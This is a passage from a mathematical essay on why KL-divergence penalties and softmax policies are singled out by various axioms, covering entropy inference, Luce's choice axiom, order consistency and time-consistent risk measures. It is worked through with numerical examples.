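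The best argument on this side is that having no information about correlation is different from knowing there is none. Jizba and Korbel say that Shannon entropy is the unique choice only with an extra axiom, "strong system independence", which lets us treat disjoint systems as independent. They give two examples from physics. In high-energy proton collisions, the sideways momentum of the particles produced fits distributions with q between 1.05 and 1.10, because the effective temperature varies between collisions, which correlates the particles. For a pair of quantum particles with a certain measured average, the Shannon rule can yield an entangled state (one with correlations that have no classical counterpart) even though a state without entanglement fits the same measurement. Rules with q of 2 or more avoid this.

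Neither case settles what the axiom should require. System independence doesn't apply to the quantum measurement, because the measurement involves both particles jointly and so doesn't give separate information about each. In the collision case, a defender of KL can answer that someone who knows the temperature varies should include this in the prior or the constraints. That reply is fair, but it helps only those who know enough about the correlation to write it down. A rule with q = 2 isn't neutral about the coins either. Any rule that returns a single distribution implies some correlation, and KL at least returns the one in the prior.

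Most of the recent work sides with Uffink. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), Jizba and Korbel derive the same family from a chain rule for entropy in which a more general operation replaces addition. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners to give up Shannon entropy when systems are strongly correlated, and *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) calls the product assumption hidden and unjustified. Korbel's review, *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), agrees. He reads system independence as requiring that each system's marginal, its own distribution within the inferred joint distribution, match what we would have inferred for that system alone. He writes that this requirement permits the whole family.

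In one counterexample, an agent faces two choices, each among three options worth 0, 1 and 2. The default is uniform, and the agent must reach an average of 1.5 in each choice. The table gives its probabilities for the three options in one of the choices.

| Order q | Planned separately | Planned together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) |
| 3/2 | (0.101, 0.298, 0.601) | (0.104, 0.292, 0.604) |
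| 2 | (0.083, 0.333, 0.583) | (0.100, 0.300, 0.600) |

The differences are small, but the requirement is exact and only KL meets it. At order 3/2, the square root of each pair's probability is a constant plus a term for each choice. We add up the pairs to get the probabilities for one choice, but the square roots of these sums do not have the form that the separate problem requires. For targets slightly above the default average of 1, expanding the solution shows the same kind of mismatch at every order except 1 (KL) and 2. Order 2 meets the requirement when the targets are mild, but fails when they are strong enough to push the probability of the worst pair to zero, as they do here.

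The coins hid this because a coin has only two sides, so its average fixes its whole distribution and the marginals have to agree.

Uffink's criticism of the proof still stands, since Shore and Johnson assumed a product that their axiom does not supply. Uffink's family remains admissible when independence is given, as it would be for two people who choose in separate rooms and share no source of randomness. But if a single agent is free to link its choices, and adding an unrelated target should not change how it acts on the first one, then every member of the family except KL is excluded. This result does not assume that the choices end up independent.

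### Meeting a target and paying a price

Even on Shore and Johnson's own reading, their theorem is about an agent with fixed targets. The free-energy objective sets no such targets and instead penalizes the agent for deviating from the default policy.

With fixed targets, only the ranking of policies by divergence matters. Any increasing function of a divergence gives the same ranking, so Rényi and Tsallis rules of the same order are interchangeable in inference. To separate them, Somazzi and Garlaschelli need a further axiom, that a uniform distribution should reveal nothing about q, which selects Rényi entropy. With a penalty, the formula itself matters. In the earlier table, chi-squared and the Rényi divergence of order 2 rank all policies identically when the default is uniform, but the agent takes the better option with probability 0.625 under chi-squared and 0.634 under Rényi.

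The Shore–Johnson theorem therefore cannot distinguish KL from its square, since minimizing either gives exactly the same answers when used as an inference rule. The two behave differently as penalties. With a KL² penalty and β = 1, an agent with one binary choice takes the better option with probability 0.856. If it also has a second, unrelated choice, the probability falls to 0.794 in each. The choices remain statistically independent, but deviating from the default in one increases the penalty for deviating in the other.

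A fixed budget makes otherwise separate choices affect each other, which may be realistic. Suppose an agent has 0.111 nats to use in a day. With one binary choice, it can raise the probability of choosing the better option from 0.5 to 0.731. If it splits the budget equally between two such choices, it reaches only 0.665 in each. A KL penalty with a constant β instead describes an agent whose penalty per nat stays the same however much it has already deliberated, so a hard decision in the morning leaves it no less able to make another in the afternoon.

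## Choice probabilities that ignore irrelevant alternatives

Several derivations start from how often an agent takes each action and how those frequencies change when the set of available actions changes. An outsider can observe these frequencies directly, but not the penalty the agent incurs for a decision. The derivations therefore impose a condition on the frequencies and infer the penalty from it.

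The condition goes back to Luce. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) states his choice axiom for two menus, one contained in the other. The probability of choosing an action in the smaller menu when the larger one is available must equal the probability of choosing anything in the smaller menu, times the probability of choosing that action when only the smaller menu is available. If all probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio of two actions' probabilities does not depend on which other actions are available. The exponential tilt in the running example satisfies the axiom. Actions 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.292 and 0.529, which become 0.356 and 0.644 if action 1 is removed, so action 3 is 1.81 times as likely as action 2 in both cases.

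Luce proved that IIA holds exactly when each action has a fixed positive weight and the agent chooses in proportion to the weights. Utility does not appear in this theorem, so the weights can depend on it in any way. For example, the rule that multiplies each default probability by 1 + βU also satisfies IIA. Under this rule, adding 10 to every utility in the example raises the probability of action 1 from 0.294 to 0.470, even though the differences in utility stay the same.

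### From ratios to an exponential

Pitis excludes such rules with a stronger condition, Policy IIA. The ratio π(a)/π(b) must equal ψ(U(a) − U(b)), with the same function ψ for every pair of actions. Now take three actions a, b and c, where a is better than b by x and b is better than c by y. The ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y).

Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's functional equation. Pitis also requires better actions to have higher probabilities, which makes ψ increasing and rules out the irregular solutions. So ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some β > 0, and the agent follows the softmax rule.

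The argument multiplies ratios, so it needs at least three actions. With only two, there is a single ratio, and consistency requires only that ψ(−d) = 1/ψ(d), which many functions satisfy. Suppose the agent takes the better of two actions with a probability given by the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which is 0.841 for a utility difference of 1 and 0.977 for a difference of 2. The odds are then 5.3 and 43. This rule works for two actions, but it violates Policy IIA when three actions have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, because multiplying the odds for the two differences of 1 gives 28, while the rule gives 43 for the difference of 2.

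The normal curve describes an agent that adds independent, normally distributed errors to its utilities and takes the action with the highest total. Pitis cites a theorem by the psychologist John Yellott that covers any agent that chooses by adding random errors to utilities. If there are three or more options and the errors are drawn independently from one distribution, IIA holds if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel, a skewed curve used to model extreme values. Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason to expect that distribution.

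### Observing the default policy

Policy IIA gives equally good actions equal probabilities, so it implies a uniform default. To allow other defaults, let the function ψ differ from pair to pair:

ψ_ab(x)ψ_bc(y) = ψ_ac(x + y).

Setting x = y = 0 shows that the ratios at equal utilities multiply consistently, so each must be a ratio of two weights, w(a)/w(b). Divide every ψ by its value at zero. Setting x or y to zero then shows that the resulting functions are all the same, and they satisfy the earlier equation. Hence

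π(a)/π(b) = [w(a)/w(b)] exp(β(U(a) − U(b))).

The weights w are the agent's default policy π0, because they describe what it does when no action is better than another. The agent therefore chooses each action with probability proportional to π0·exp(βU). Pitis calls this a generalized IIA, with π0·exp(βU) as the Luce weights.

An observer can estimate the default from behaviour if different actions sometimes have the same consequence. Matějka and McKay consider actions whose consequences vary, such as three actions that each yield a mug, a pen or a T-shirt depending on the occasion. They replace IIA with two axioms. The first is that the ratio of two actions' probabilities stays the same when only the consequence of some other action changes. The second is that when two actions have the same consequence, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on what that consequence is. If the agent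 takes each of at least three actions some of the time, the axioms hold exactly when its choice probabilities can be written as default weights tilted by a utility for each consequence. When two actions both yield a mug, the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of their default weights, so the observer can estimate it from those occasions.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues vary the time available instead. With no time to deliberate, the agent chooses according to its default. As the deadline lengthens, β rises, and the change in the log odds of two actions measures how strongly deliberation favours one over the other. In the running example at β = 1, the log odds of action 3 over action 1 rise by 2 and those of action 2 over action 1 rise by 1, matching the differences in utility. Their additional axiom is that comparisons between such changes never reverse. If the preference for action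 3 over action 1 appears stronger than the preference for action 2 over action 1 after one second, it must also appear stronger after ten. Together with Luce's axiom and continuity, this implies that the choice probabilities at every deadline are a tilt of the same default by the same utilities, with only β changing.

### From probabilities to the penalty

To get from choice probabilities to a penalty, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, assume an objective in which the penalty is unknown,

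Σ [π(a)U(a) − c(π(a))],

where c is strictly convex and is the same function for every action and every menu. They show that behaviour of this kind satisfies IIA after one common rescaling of the probabilities, and that, when the observer has the choices from all menus of two and three actions, the converse holds too. Ordinary IIA is the case that needs no rescaling, and it forces c to be the entropy penalty.

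To see why, compare two actions at the optimum. The slopes of their penalties, c′(π(a)) and c′(π(b)), differ by U(a) − U(b), whatever else is on the menu. Under IIA, enlarging the menu multiplies both probabilities by the same factor s. The difference between c′(sπ(a)) and c′(sπ(b)) must then be the same for every s. With a sufficiently rich set of utilities and menus, this is possible only if c′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so

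c(p) = αp log p + γp + δ, with α > 0.

The γ terms add up to a constant because the probabilities sum to one, and the δ terms do not depend on the policy, so only the entropy term affects choice, with coefficient α = 1/β. For a non-uniform default π0, adding the conjugate utility, (1/β) log π0(a), turns the entropy penalty into a penalty on the KL divergence from the default.

The same reasoning excludes the other differentiable f-divergences if the default probabilities of the remaining actions keep their ratios when the menu changes. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 1, the agent in the running example takes action 2 slightly more often than action 3 (0.345 against 0.330). Without action 1 on the menu, it takes action 3 more often than action 2 (0.520 against 0.480).

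Pitis measured such violations in a simulation of the Tsallis family of entropies, using sets of five and ten actions. He fixed two actions' utilities at 1 and 0, drew the remaining utilities 500 times from the range −3 to 3, and recorded how much the log ratio of those two actions' probabilities varied at β = 1. The standard deviation was zero only at order 1, which is Shannon entropy, as the theory implies. The simulation also measures the size of the violations at other orders, but above order 1 that size is hard to interpret. The policies there can give an action zero probability, and the log ratio grows in magnitude without limit as either action's probability approaches zero, so a few draws can dominate the standard deviation.

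### The value of having a choice

An agent's choices from a menu are not enough to infer the menu's value. In the formula for c, raising δ lowers a menu's value by the same amount for each action on it but does not change any choice. Fudenberg and colleagues note that one therefore cannot tell from such data whether an agent prefers larger menus. This matters in reinforcement learning because the value of a later menu influences the choices that lead to it.

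To determine that value, Pitis first has to deal with a conflict with expected utility theory. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a uniform default and β = 1, the softmax policy has an average utility of 1.575. Adding the policy's entropy gives 2.408, which is more than the best action's utility of 2.

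Pitis responds by separating chance, which is randomness that the environment imposes, from choice. He keeps the independence axiom for chance and applies it only to lotteries over plans in which the agent never randomizes. He adds dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent ranks two plans that share a first action by how it ranks what follows. Together these axioms give the usual recursion, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to. Pitis then assumes that the recursion still holds when the agent will randomize in those later states.

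At a point of choice he imposes different conditions, on the grounds that an agent with options can still adapt to new information, while an agent facing a lottery cannot. Besides Policy IIA and the requirement that better actions be more probable, there are two conditions on the value V of a menu:

- **Value monotonicity:** improving an action never lowers V.
- **Value IIA:** an action's probability depends only on how much V would fall if that action were removed, through one function that applies to all menus.

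With at least three actions and discount factors bounded below 1, his theorem states that an agent satisfies all these conditions if and only if, for some β > 0, it follows the softmax rule and values each menu at

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(a)).

V equals expected utility plus the policy's entropy divided by β. In the example, removing the third action lowers V from 2.408 to 1.313, a loss of 1.094, and the action's probability is 1 − exp(−1.094) = 0.665. Removing the first action lowers V by 0.094, and the same formula gives its probability, 0.090.

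The proof of the entropy bonus works with the function f(p), the loss from removing an action that has probability p. A menu of two actions is worth the first action's utility plus the loss from removing the second. It is also worth the second action's utility plus the loss from removing the first. Equating these and using the softmax rule gives

f(p) − f(1−p) = (1/β) log(p/(1−p)).

The value of a menu of three actions must be the same whether one adds action 2 or action 3 first, which gives a second equation for f. The function −(1/β) log(1−p) solves both equations. Let h be the difference between f and this solution. Pitis shows that h is continuous, is zero at p = 0 and satisfies h(p) = h(1−p). If h had a positive maximum at some p, h would also take that value at p(1−p) by the three-action equation. Repeating this step gives points ever closer to zero where h has the same positive value,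 which contradicts h being continuous and zero at p = 0. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere. Adding the actions one at a time then gives the formula for V. In the example, the first action is worth 0, the second adds 1.313 and the third adds 1.094.

Pitis admits that Value IIA is a strong assumption on which much of his derivation depends, and he offers two replacements that are equivalent to it given his other assumptions. The first is marginal consistency, which requires that a small increase in an action's utility raise V by that increase times the action's probability. Adding up these changes in V as the action's utility rises from minus infinity recovers the loss function f. The second is to assume that V is the maximum of the separable objective studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, and then use their result. Choosing among the three assumptions is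 largely a matter of presentation. Marginal consistency seems the easiest to accept, but someone who doubts that a menu can be worth more than its best action has no reason to accept any of them. As Pitis says, the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable.

The premium for choice can also grow without limit. In one of Pitis's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, and a risky action, which gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always choosing the safe action is worth 20. But if β is below about 0.382, the recursion for V has no finite solution, because the agent still chooses the risky action with some probability and the premium compounds. Pitis removes the problem with a further axiom, under which the far future eventually stops mattering whatever the agent does.

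The theorem for the entropy bonus does not automatically extend to the KL penalty. Pitis notes that one existing method, which values a menu by the log of the average of exp(βU), divided by β, violates Value IIA. This value is the KL certainty equivalent under a uniform default. Whether the violation occurs depends on how the default changes when an action is removed. In the running example, removing action 1 and renormalizing the default over the other two actions gives (0.6, 0.4) and raises the certainty equivalent from 1.027 to 1.523. The agent gains from losing an option, which Pitis's conditions forbid.

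Suppose instead that the habit remains and the agent incurs a penalty for suppressing it. The certainty equivalent then falls by 0.197, and the first action's probability is 1 − exp(−0.197) = 0.179, as Value IIA requires. But a menu containing only action 3 is then worth 0.391 instead of 2, because the agent still incurs the penalty for always taking that action. Pitis assumes that a menu with a single action is worth that action's utility, so his theorem covers this agent only if we first add (1/β) log π0(a) to each action's utility.

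### Menus that should change the ratio

Limited attention is a reason to doubt IIA for the agents this theory describes. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that an agent with limited cognitive resources might distinguish two options more carefully when it is likely to choose one of them than when they are part of a long menu. A penalty of −log p for each action has this effect. If one option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the agent chooses the better option 1.62 times as often as the worse one on a menu of two, but only 1.10 times as often as each worse one on a menu of eleven. Under the entropy penalty with β = 1, the ratio is e ≈ 2.72 on both menus.

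Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, keep entropy but let the weight on it vary with the menu. They show that this is equivalent to a relaxed IIA, in which the ratios from different menus agree only after a transformation specific to each menu. They credit the case of a constant weight, where ordinary IIA holds, to Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality*. Relaxing IIA allows for the compromise effect, in which people favour an option more once a new option makes it the middle one. It also makes β depend on the menu as well as the agent.

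One of Pitis's own examples casts doubt on his view that IIA is compelling when actions are independent. A learner believes that option a is worth 2 or 5 with even odds, option b is worth 0 or 4 with even odds, and option c is worth exactly 3. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each option from the learner's beliefs and chooses the option with the highest value. Between a and b alone, it chooses a three times as often as b. With c available, it chooses a only twice as often as b, because it chooses c when the values drawn for a and b are 2 and 0. This violates IIA even though the three values are independent and Thompson sampling is a sensible way to explore.

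Pitis recommends testing IIA by checking whether the log ratio of two actions' probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed. This test can mislead if the data come from many people. Suppose half of a group of travellers choose the car three times as often as the bus and almost never take a train. The other half choose the bus three times as often as the car, and take the train three times in four when there is one. Without a train, cars and buses are equally popular overall. With a train, the car is 1.86 times as popular as the bus, even though each traveller satisfies IIA. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) proposes an axiom for such mixed populations, "independence of irrelevant decisions". It requires predictions for one decision to stay the same when the analyst also models an unrelated one. Mixtures of softmax choosers satisfy it, even when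 their choices in the two decisions are correlated.

### Ten paraphrases and one other answer

The best-known objection to IIA concerns duplicates. Gerard Debreu raised it in 1960, and textbooks usually illustrate it with a red bus and a blue bus. In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another and one of which is different. The softmax rule gives each answer the same probability, so the content the paraphrases share is ten times as likely as the distinct answer (about 91% versus 9%) only because it appears in ten wordings.

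The distortion disappears if π0 instead gives the distinct answer probability 0.5 and each of the ten paraphrases 0.05. Since the utilities are equal, the tilted policy is the same as the default, and each of the two contents gets 50%. The 91% came from a default that was uniform over wordings, and the KL penalty only preserved it. The objection therefore applies to the choice of π0, which requires deciding which answers count as the same and how much probability each group should have. No axiom about ratios determines those decisions.

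The repair also has to change with the menu. If nine of the paraphrases are removed and the default keeps its ratios, the last paraphrase gets 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, and the distinct answer now gets the 91%. Keeping the split at 50:50 requires raising the remaining paraphrase's default probability relative to the distinct answer's, which breaks IIA between menus. Designers also lose what Pitis considers a practical advantage of IIA, that they can add and remove actions without recalibrating the rest.

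Matějka and McKay describe an agent that makes this adjustment itself. Before it learns what the actions are worth, it chooses the default that maximizes its average certainty equivalent. The agent must know in advance which actions are duplicates. If it knows that two buses will always be equally good, only their combined default probability affects this average, so adding the second bus changes nothing. With this adjustment, adding an action can also make an existing one more likely, which neither IIA nor any model with random errors in utility allows.

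Economists usually handle this with the nested logit, which here puts the paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another. If μ is the inverse temperature between nests and β is the one within them, ten equal paraphrases make their nest worth (log 10)/β more than a single answer, so the odds in favour of the nest are 10^(μ/β). The paraphrases still get 91% of the probability if β equals μ, 76% if β is twice μ, and 56% if it is ten times μ. The split reaches 50:50 only in the limit as β/μ goes to infinity.

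IIA still holds within each nest, but the modeller has to choose the nests and set an extra parameter for each one. Pitis thinks this could be worth the effort when training language models on human preferences. He cites Xu and colleagues, who found that reward models built on IIA misrank answers when one category contains many near-duplicates. He knows of no one who has developed a nested version yet. Any such version would need a rule for partial resemblance, because an answer that shares one claim with the paraphrases and contradicts another does not clearly belong in either nest.

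## Consistency across successive utilities and successive decisions

An agent may learn of reasons to change its policy at different times. A commuter might learn in March that the train has become faster, and in April that it has become cheaper. Let U1 and U2 be the utilities of these two changes. She could respond to U1 in March, take the resulting policy as her new default, and respond to U2 in April. Or she could learn of both changes at once and respond to U1 + U2. A penalty is order-consistent if both procedures lead to the same final policy for every default and every pair of utilities.

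The exponential tilt passes this test. Responding to U1 and then to U2 multiplies each default probability by exp(βU1) and then by exp(βU2), which is the same as multiplying it once by exp(β(U1 + U2)). Rescaling the probabilities at each step doesn't change their ratios, so the final policy is the same as the one from responding to U1 + U2 all at once.

Under a chi-squared penalty, responding to two utilities in succession, with the first policy as the default for the second, can give a different policy from responding once to their sum. The optimal policy multiplies each default probability by 1 + β(U − m)/2, where m is the average utility under the default, provided that none of these factors is negative. Take two actions with a uniform default, β = 1 and U1 = U2 = (0, 1). The first response raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.625. Since m is now also 0.625, the second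 response multiplies that probability by 1.1875, giving 0.742, whereas responding once to (0, 2) gives 0.750. Under KL, the two responses raise the probability to 0.731 and then 0.881, and a single response to (0, 2) also gives 0.881.

With three actions, the difference can change which action is most likely. The table splits the running example's utilities, (0, 1, 2), into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), with β = 1.

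| How the utility arrives | Policy under chi-squared | Policy under KL |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | (0.325, 0.345, 0.330) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| Action 2's utility first | (0.353, 0.336, 0.311) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| Action 3's utility first | (0.352, 0.331, 0.317) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |

An agent with the chi-squared penalty favours action 2 if it learns everything at once, but otherwise still favours action 1, the worst of the three.

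### The theorem of Bissiri and Walker

Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, consider a person who has a prior over an unknown quantity and receives pieces of information, each of which assigns a loss to every possible value of that quantity. The person's new belief minimizes expected loss plus an f-divergence from the prior. Bissiri and Walker prove that KL is the only f-divergence, up to a constant factor, for which updating on the pieces one after another always gives the same belief as updating on them all at once. Choosing a policy is the same problem, with the default policy as the prior and losses as negative utilities.

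The proof first excludes penalties that can push a probability to zero. Under chi-squared with β = 1 and a uniform default over two actions, U1 = (0, 4) reduces the first action's probability to exactly zero. If U2 = (4, 0) then arrives, the agent can't return to the first action, because any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence from the new default. Had the agent received the sum of the two utilities, (4, 4), in one step, it would have stayed at 50:50.

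For the remaining penalties, let p0 be an action's default probability, p1 its probability after U1 and p2 its probability after U2. Let d1 and d2 be its advantages in utility over the only other action. At the optimum,

f′(p1/p0) − f′((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = βd1.

The same equation holds for the move from p1 to p2, with d2 on the right. For the direct move from p0 to p2 the right side is β(d1 + d2), so the left sides must add up too. Now hold x = p1/p0 and y = p2/p1 fixed and let p0 shrink towards zero. The other action's probability then stays close to 1 throughout, its ratios tend to 1, and what remains is

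f′(xy) = f′(x) + f′(y) − f′(1).

This is Cauchy's equation in its multiplicative form, so f′ is a logarithm plus a constant and the divergence is k times KL, for some k > 0. Bissiri and Walker don't assume that f is differentiable, but derive it from order consistency. (The update rule printed in their theorem contains exp(−k·loss). A penalty of k times KL gives exp(−loss/k).)

Two actions are enough for this proof, but it needs every default. It also needs the penalty to be an f-divergence, and this restriction matters more than it may seem, because every Bregman divergence passes the same test as long as no probability reaches zero. Under a Bregman penalty the default acts like an extra utility, and utilities that arrive one after another simply add up. For example, the convex function −Σ log π gives the penalty

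Σ [π/π0 − log(π/π0) − 1].

In the two-action problem, it raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.618 and then to 0.707. A single response also gives 0.707.

A smooth, strictly convex penalty that never rules out an action is order-consistent only if it is a Bregman divergence. At the optimum, the slopes of the penalty equal βU, up to a constant shared by all actions. Order consistency therefore requires the slopes for the move from π0 to π2 to equal the sum of those for the moves from π0 to π1 and from π1 to π2, for any π1. This is possible only if each is the difference between a function of the end point and the same function of the starting point, which is the Bregman form. The theorem thus identifies KL as the intersection of the f-divergences and the Bregman divergences, as Jiao and colleagues also did. Someone who rejects invariance under splitting an action has no reason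 to accept this conclusion.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, use the result to extend Bayesian statistics to problems without a full probability model. A statistician who wants only the median of a population can use the loss |θ − x| for a candidate median θ and an observation x. The update multiplies the prior by exp(−loss), which is Bayes' rule when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker call their assumptions "minimal", but these include measuring the distance from the prior by an f-divergence.

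Order consistency does not fix the weight on the loss either. In an analysis of how southern US states voted between 1900 and 1968, two settings of the calibration method gave weights of 0.0036 and 0.0012. The paper describes the weight as quite stable, but this threefold difference cubes the odds between any two groupings of the states that the prior treats as equally likely.

### Order consistency for an agent that pays

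Order consistency is hard to reject for beliefs, because two people who start with the same prior and see the same evidence should not disagree just because they read it in a different order. It is easier to reject for policies, because the test assumes that the agent's last policy fully replaces its old default. If the commuter's habit moves only halfway towards her March policy, even KL fails the test. In the two-action example, her new default would give the better action a probability of 0.616, and responding to U2 would raise it to 0.813 instead of 0.881.

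Order consistency also constrains only the final policy, not the total penalty incurred in reaching it. In the same example, the two successive KL penalties are 0.111 and 0.067, for a total of 0.178, while moving directly to the final policy incurs 0.328. If the agent collects each utility as it arrives, this reduction of 0.150 equals what it loses by collecting U1 under the intermediate policy, so its net payoff is 1.434 either way. But an agent that acts only once, after responding to both utilities, keeps the reduction. It could bring the total penalty close to zero by splitting the utility into ever smaller pieces. This is harmless in statistics, where the divergence is not a penalty anyone incurs, but if the penalty represents an agent's effort, it is a reason to doubt that each intermediate policy becomes the new default without further effort.

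As the pieces shrink, the chi-squared agent's probability of taking the better action falls from 0.750 towards 0.731, which is what the exponential tilt gives with half the β. More generally, any f-divergence with a continuous, positive second derivative leads to an exponential tilt with β divided by f″(1), because all such divergences are approximately proportional to KL near the default. An agent that makes each slightly adjusted policy its new default will therefore end up close to an exponential tilt under many different penalties, so observing a tilt in such an agent is weak evidence that its penalty is KL.

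### The value of a problem that unfolds over time

Another derivation starts from the value V(X) of a decision problem, where X is the utility the agent would get by following its default. X is random because the default randomizes over actions. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, study such values in finance, where V measures the risk of a position whose outcome becomes known gradually. With the signs changed so that larger is better, their conditions are as follows.

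- Zero utility for certain has value 0, and raising utilities never lowers V.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to V.
- Law invariance: V depends only on the probability distribution of X.
- Time consistency: replacing a later part of the problem with its value at that point leaves V unchanged.
- Relevance: a possible loss, with no possible gain, has negative value.

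The only values that satisfy all of them are

V(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where E is the average under the default and β can be positive or negative, together with two limiting cases, the plain average and the worst case. For positive β this is the certainty equivalent of the free-energy objective. Relevance excludes the best case, which is the value for a classical maximizer, because such an agent ignores any loss it can avoid.

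Time consistency and law invariance do most of the work. Together with monotonicity and continuity, they already imply that V(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some increasing function u, which means averaging on a transformed scale and then transforming back. Translation invariance then requires u(x + m) to rank random quantities in the same way as u(x), so for every m there are numbers a(m) > 0 and b(m) with

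u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m).

If u is differentiable, taking the derivative in x gives u′(x + m) = a(m)u′(x). So u′ turns sums into products, up to a constant factor, and u must be exponential or linear.

Kupper and Schachermayer prove their theorem for risk measures by building every problem out of small coin tosses. At β = 1, an even toss between +0.1 and −0.1 has a value of about 0.005. Subtracting that amount gives the toss a value of zero, and by translation invariance the same correction works at any running total. Time consistency then implies that a series of corrected tosses, stopped according to some rule, has the same value as its starting total. With small enough tosses, a suitable stopping rule can reproduce almost any distribution of utility, so the values of the tosses determine the values of all problems. The proof assumes that V applies to every distribution and to problems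 with any number of stages, which is a strong assumption for a theory about one agent with three actions.

In the running example, the group of actions 2 and 3 is worth 1.523 under the KL penalty. Replacing the group with a single option of that value gives log(0.5 + 0.5·e^1.523) ≈ 1.027, the same as for the original problem. Under a chi-squared penalty with β = 1, the value is the average utility plus a quarter of its variance, again provided that no probability reaches zero. The group is then worth 1.46, and replacing it with a single option of that value gives 0.863, whereas the original problem is worth 0.853.

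Law invariance is questionable because, as *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) points out, it excludes any dependence on when uncertainty resolves and through what information. If V may depend on these too, the agent can use a different law-invariant value at each stage and still be time-consistent. For example, an agent can apply the chi-squared value stage by stage and accept that the grouped problem is worth 0.863 and the ungrouped one 0.853. The nested logit is another example, with one β between nests and another within them. Anyone who thinks stages are a real feature of how an agent decides can therefore keep time consistency and reject KL.

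### Recovering the penalty from the value

A value is not yet a penalty. To get from one to the other, suppose that V is the highest achievable expected utility minus some convex penalty D(π‖π0). Convex duality, the theory that links such maxima to the functions behind them, then gives the penalty as

D(π‖π0) = max over U of [Σ π(a)U(a) − V(U)].

For the log-of-mean-exponential value, the bracket equals KL(π‖π0)/β − KL(π‖τ)/β, where τ is the tilt for U. This follows from the identity used earlier to show that the tilt is the optimal policy. The bracket is largest when the second term is zero, which happens when τ = π. Choosing U = (1/β) log(π/π0) makes τ equal π, so D is KL(π‖π0)/β. When π is the tilt in the running example, the utilities (0, 1, 2) attain the maximum, 1.350 − 1.027 = 0.323.

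Lacker (2015), in *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences*, shows that this correspondence holds in general. Each law-invariant risk measure has its own divergence, and time consistency of the risk measure corresponds to the chain rule for the divergence. The theorem about values is therefore not independent support for KL. It assumes the chain rule in a form that people may find easier to judge, since it concerns the value of a problem rather than the cost of effort.

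### Caution about beliefs, with the sign reversed

In economics, theorems of this kind mostly describe caution. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent modelled a person who has a best guess q about the state of the world but does not fully trust it. This person values an option that yields utility u(s) in state s at

min over p of [Σ p(s)u(s) + θ KL(p‖q)], with θ > 0.

The cautious person values the option as if an opponent chose the probabilities to do harm but was penalized for moving them away from q. If the running example's default probabilities and utilities describe three states, and θ = 1, the cautious person values the option at 0.450. Its average utility is 0.700, and an agent that could choose among the three as actions would value them at 1.027.

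In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) identifies an axiom that singles out KL. He starts from the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, which replace θ KL(p‖q) with almost any convex penalty on p. Their axioms include a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and uncertainty aversion, which means that mixing two equally good options never makes the person worse off. Strzalecki adds the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that if two options give the same result in some states, their ranking must not depend on what that result is. With at least three states that matter to the person, the penalty must then be a multiple of KL, or the person maximizes expected utility under q. With only two states, the principle adds almost no restriction, because options that agree in one state can differ only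 in the other.

A cautious person with a chi-squared penalty violates the principle. For example, suppose three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One bet yields 0.36 in states 2 and 3, and another yields nothing in state 2 and 1 in state 3. If both bets yield nothing in state 1, the person prefers the first, valuing it at 0.172 and the second at 0.160. If both yield 3 in state 1, the person prefers the second, valuing it at 1.248 and the first at 1.244. With a KL penalty, the person prefers the first bet in both cases.

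The proof uses the same equation as the theorem on values. The variational axioms make the value translation-invariant, and the sure-thing principle implies that options are ranked by the average of some function φ of utility. An increasing φ can satisfy both conditions only if it is linear or exponential, and uncertainty aversion restricts the exponential case to −exp(−u/θ).

Strzalecki's axioms explain why many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one whose mix they don't know. They don't describe how an agent chooses what to do. With a prize worth 1 and θ = 1, the known urn is worth 0.5 and the unknown one 0.380, because nature is modeled as shifting the probabilities against the person. Someone who could influence the draw in their own favor, at a KL penalty with β = 1, would value the unknown urn at 0.620.

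The mathematics carries over if we negate every utility and reverse every ranking. The sure-thing principle keeps its form, but uncertainty aversion becomes the opposite condition, that mixing two equally good problems never helps. This condition suits an agent that chooses its actions. For example, under a uniform default with β = 1, the utilities (0, 2) and (2, 0) are each worth 1.434, because the agent can shift probability towards the better action. Their average, (1, 1), is worth only 1, because neither action is better.

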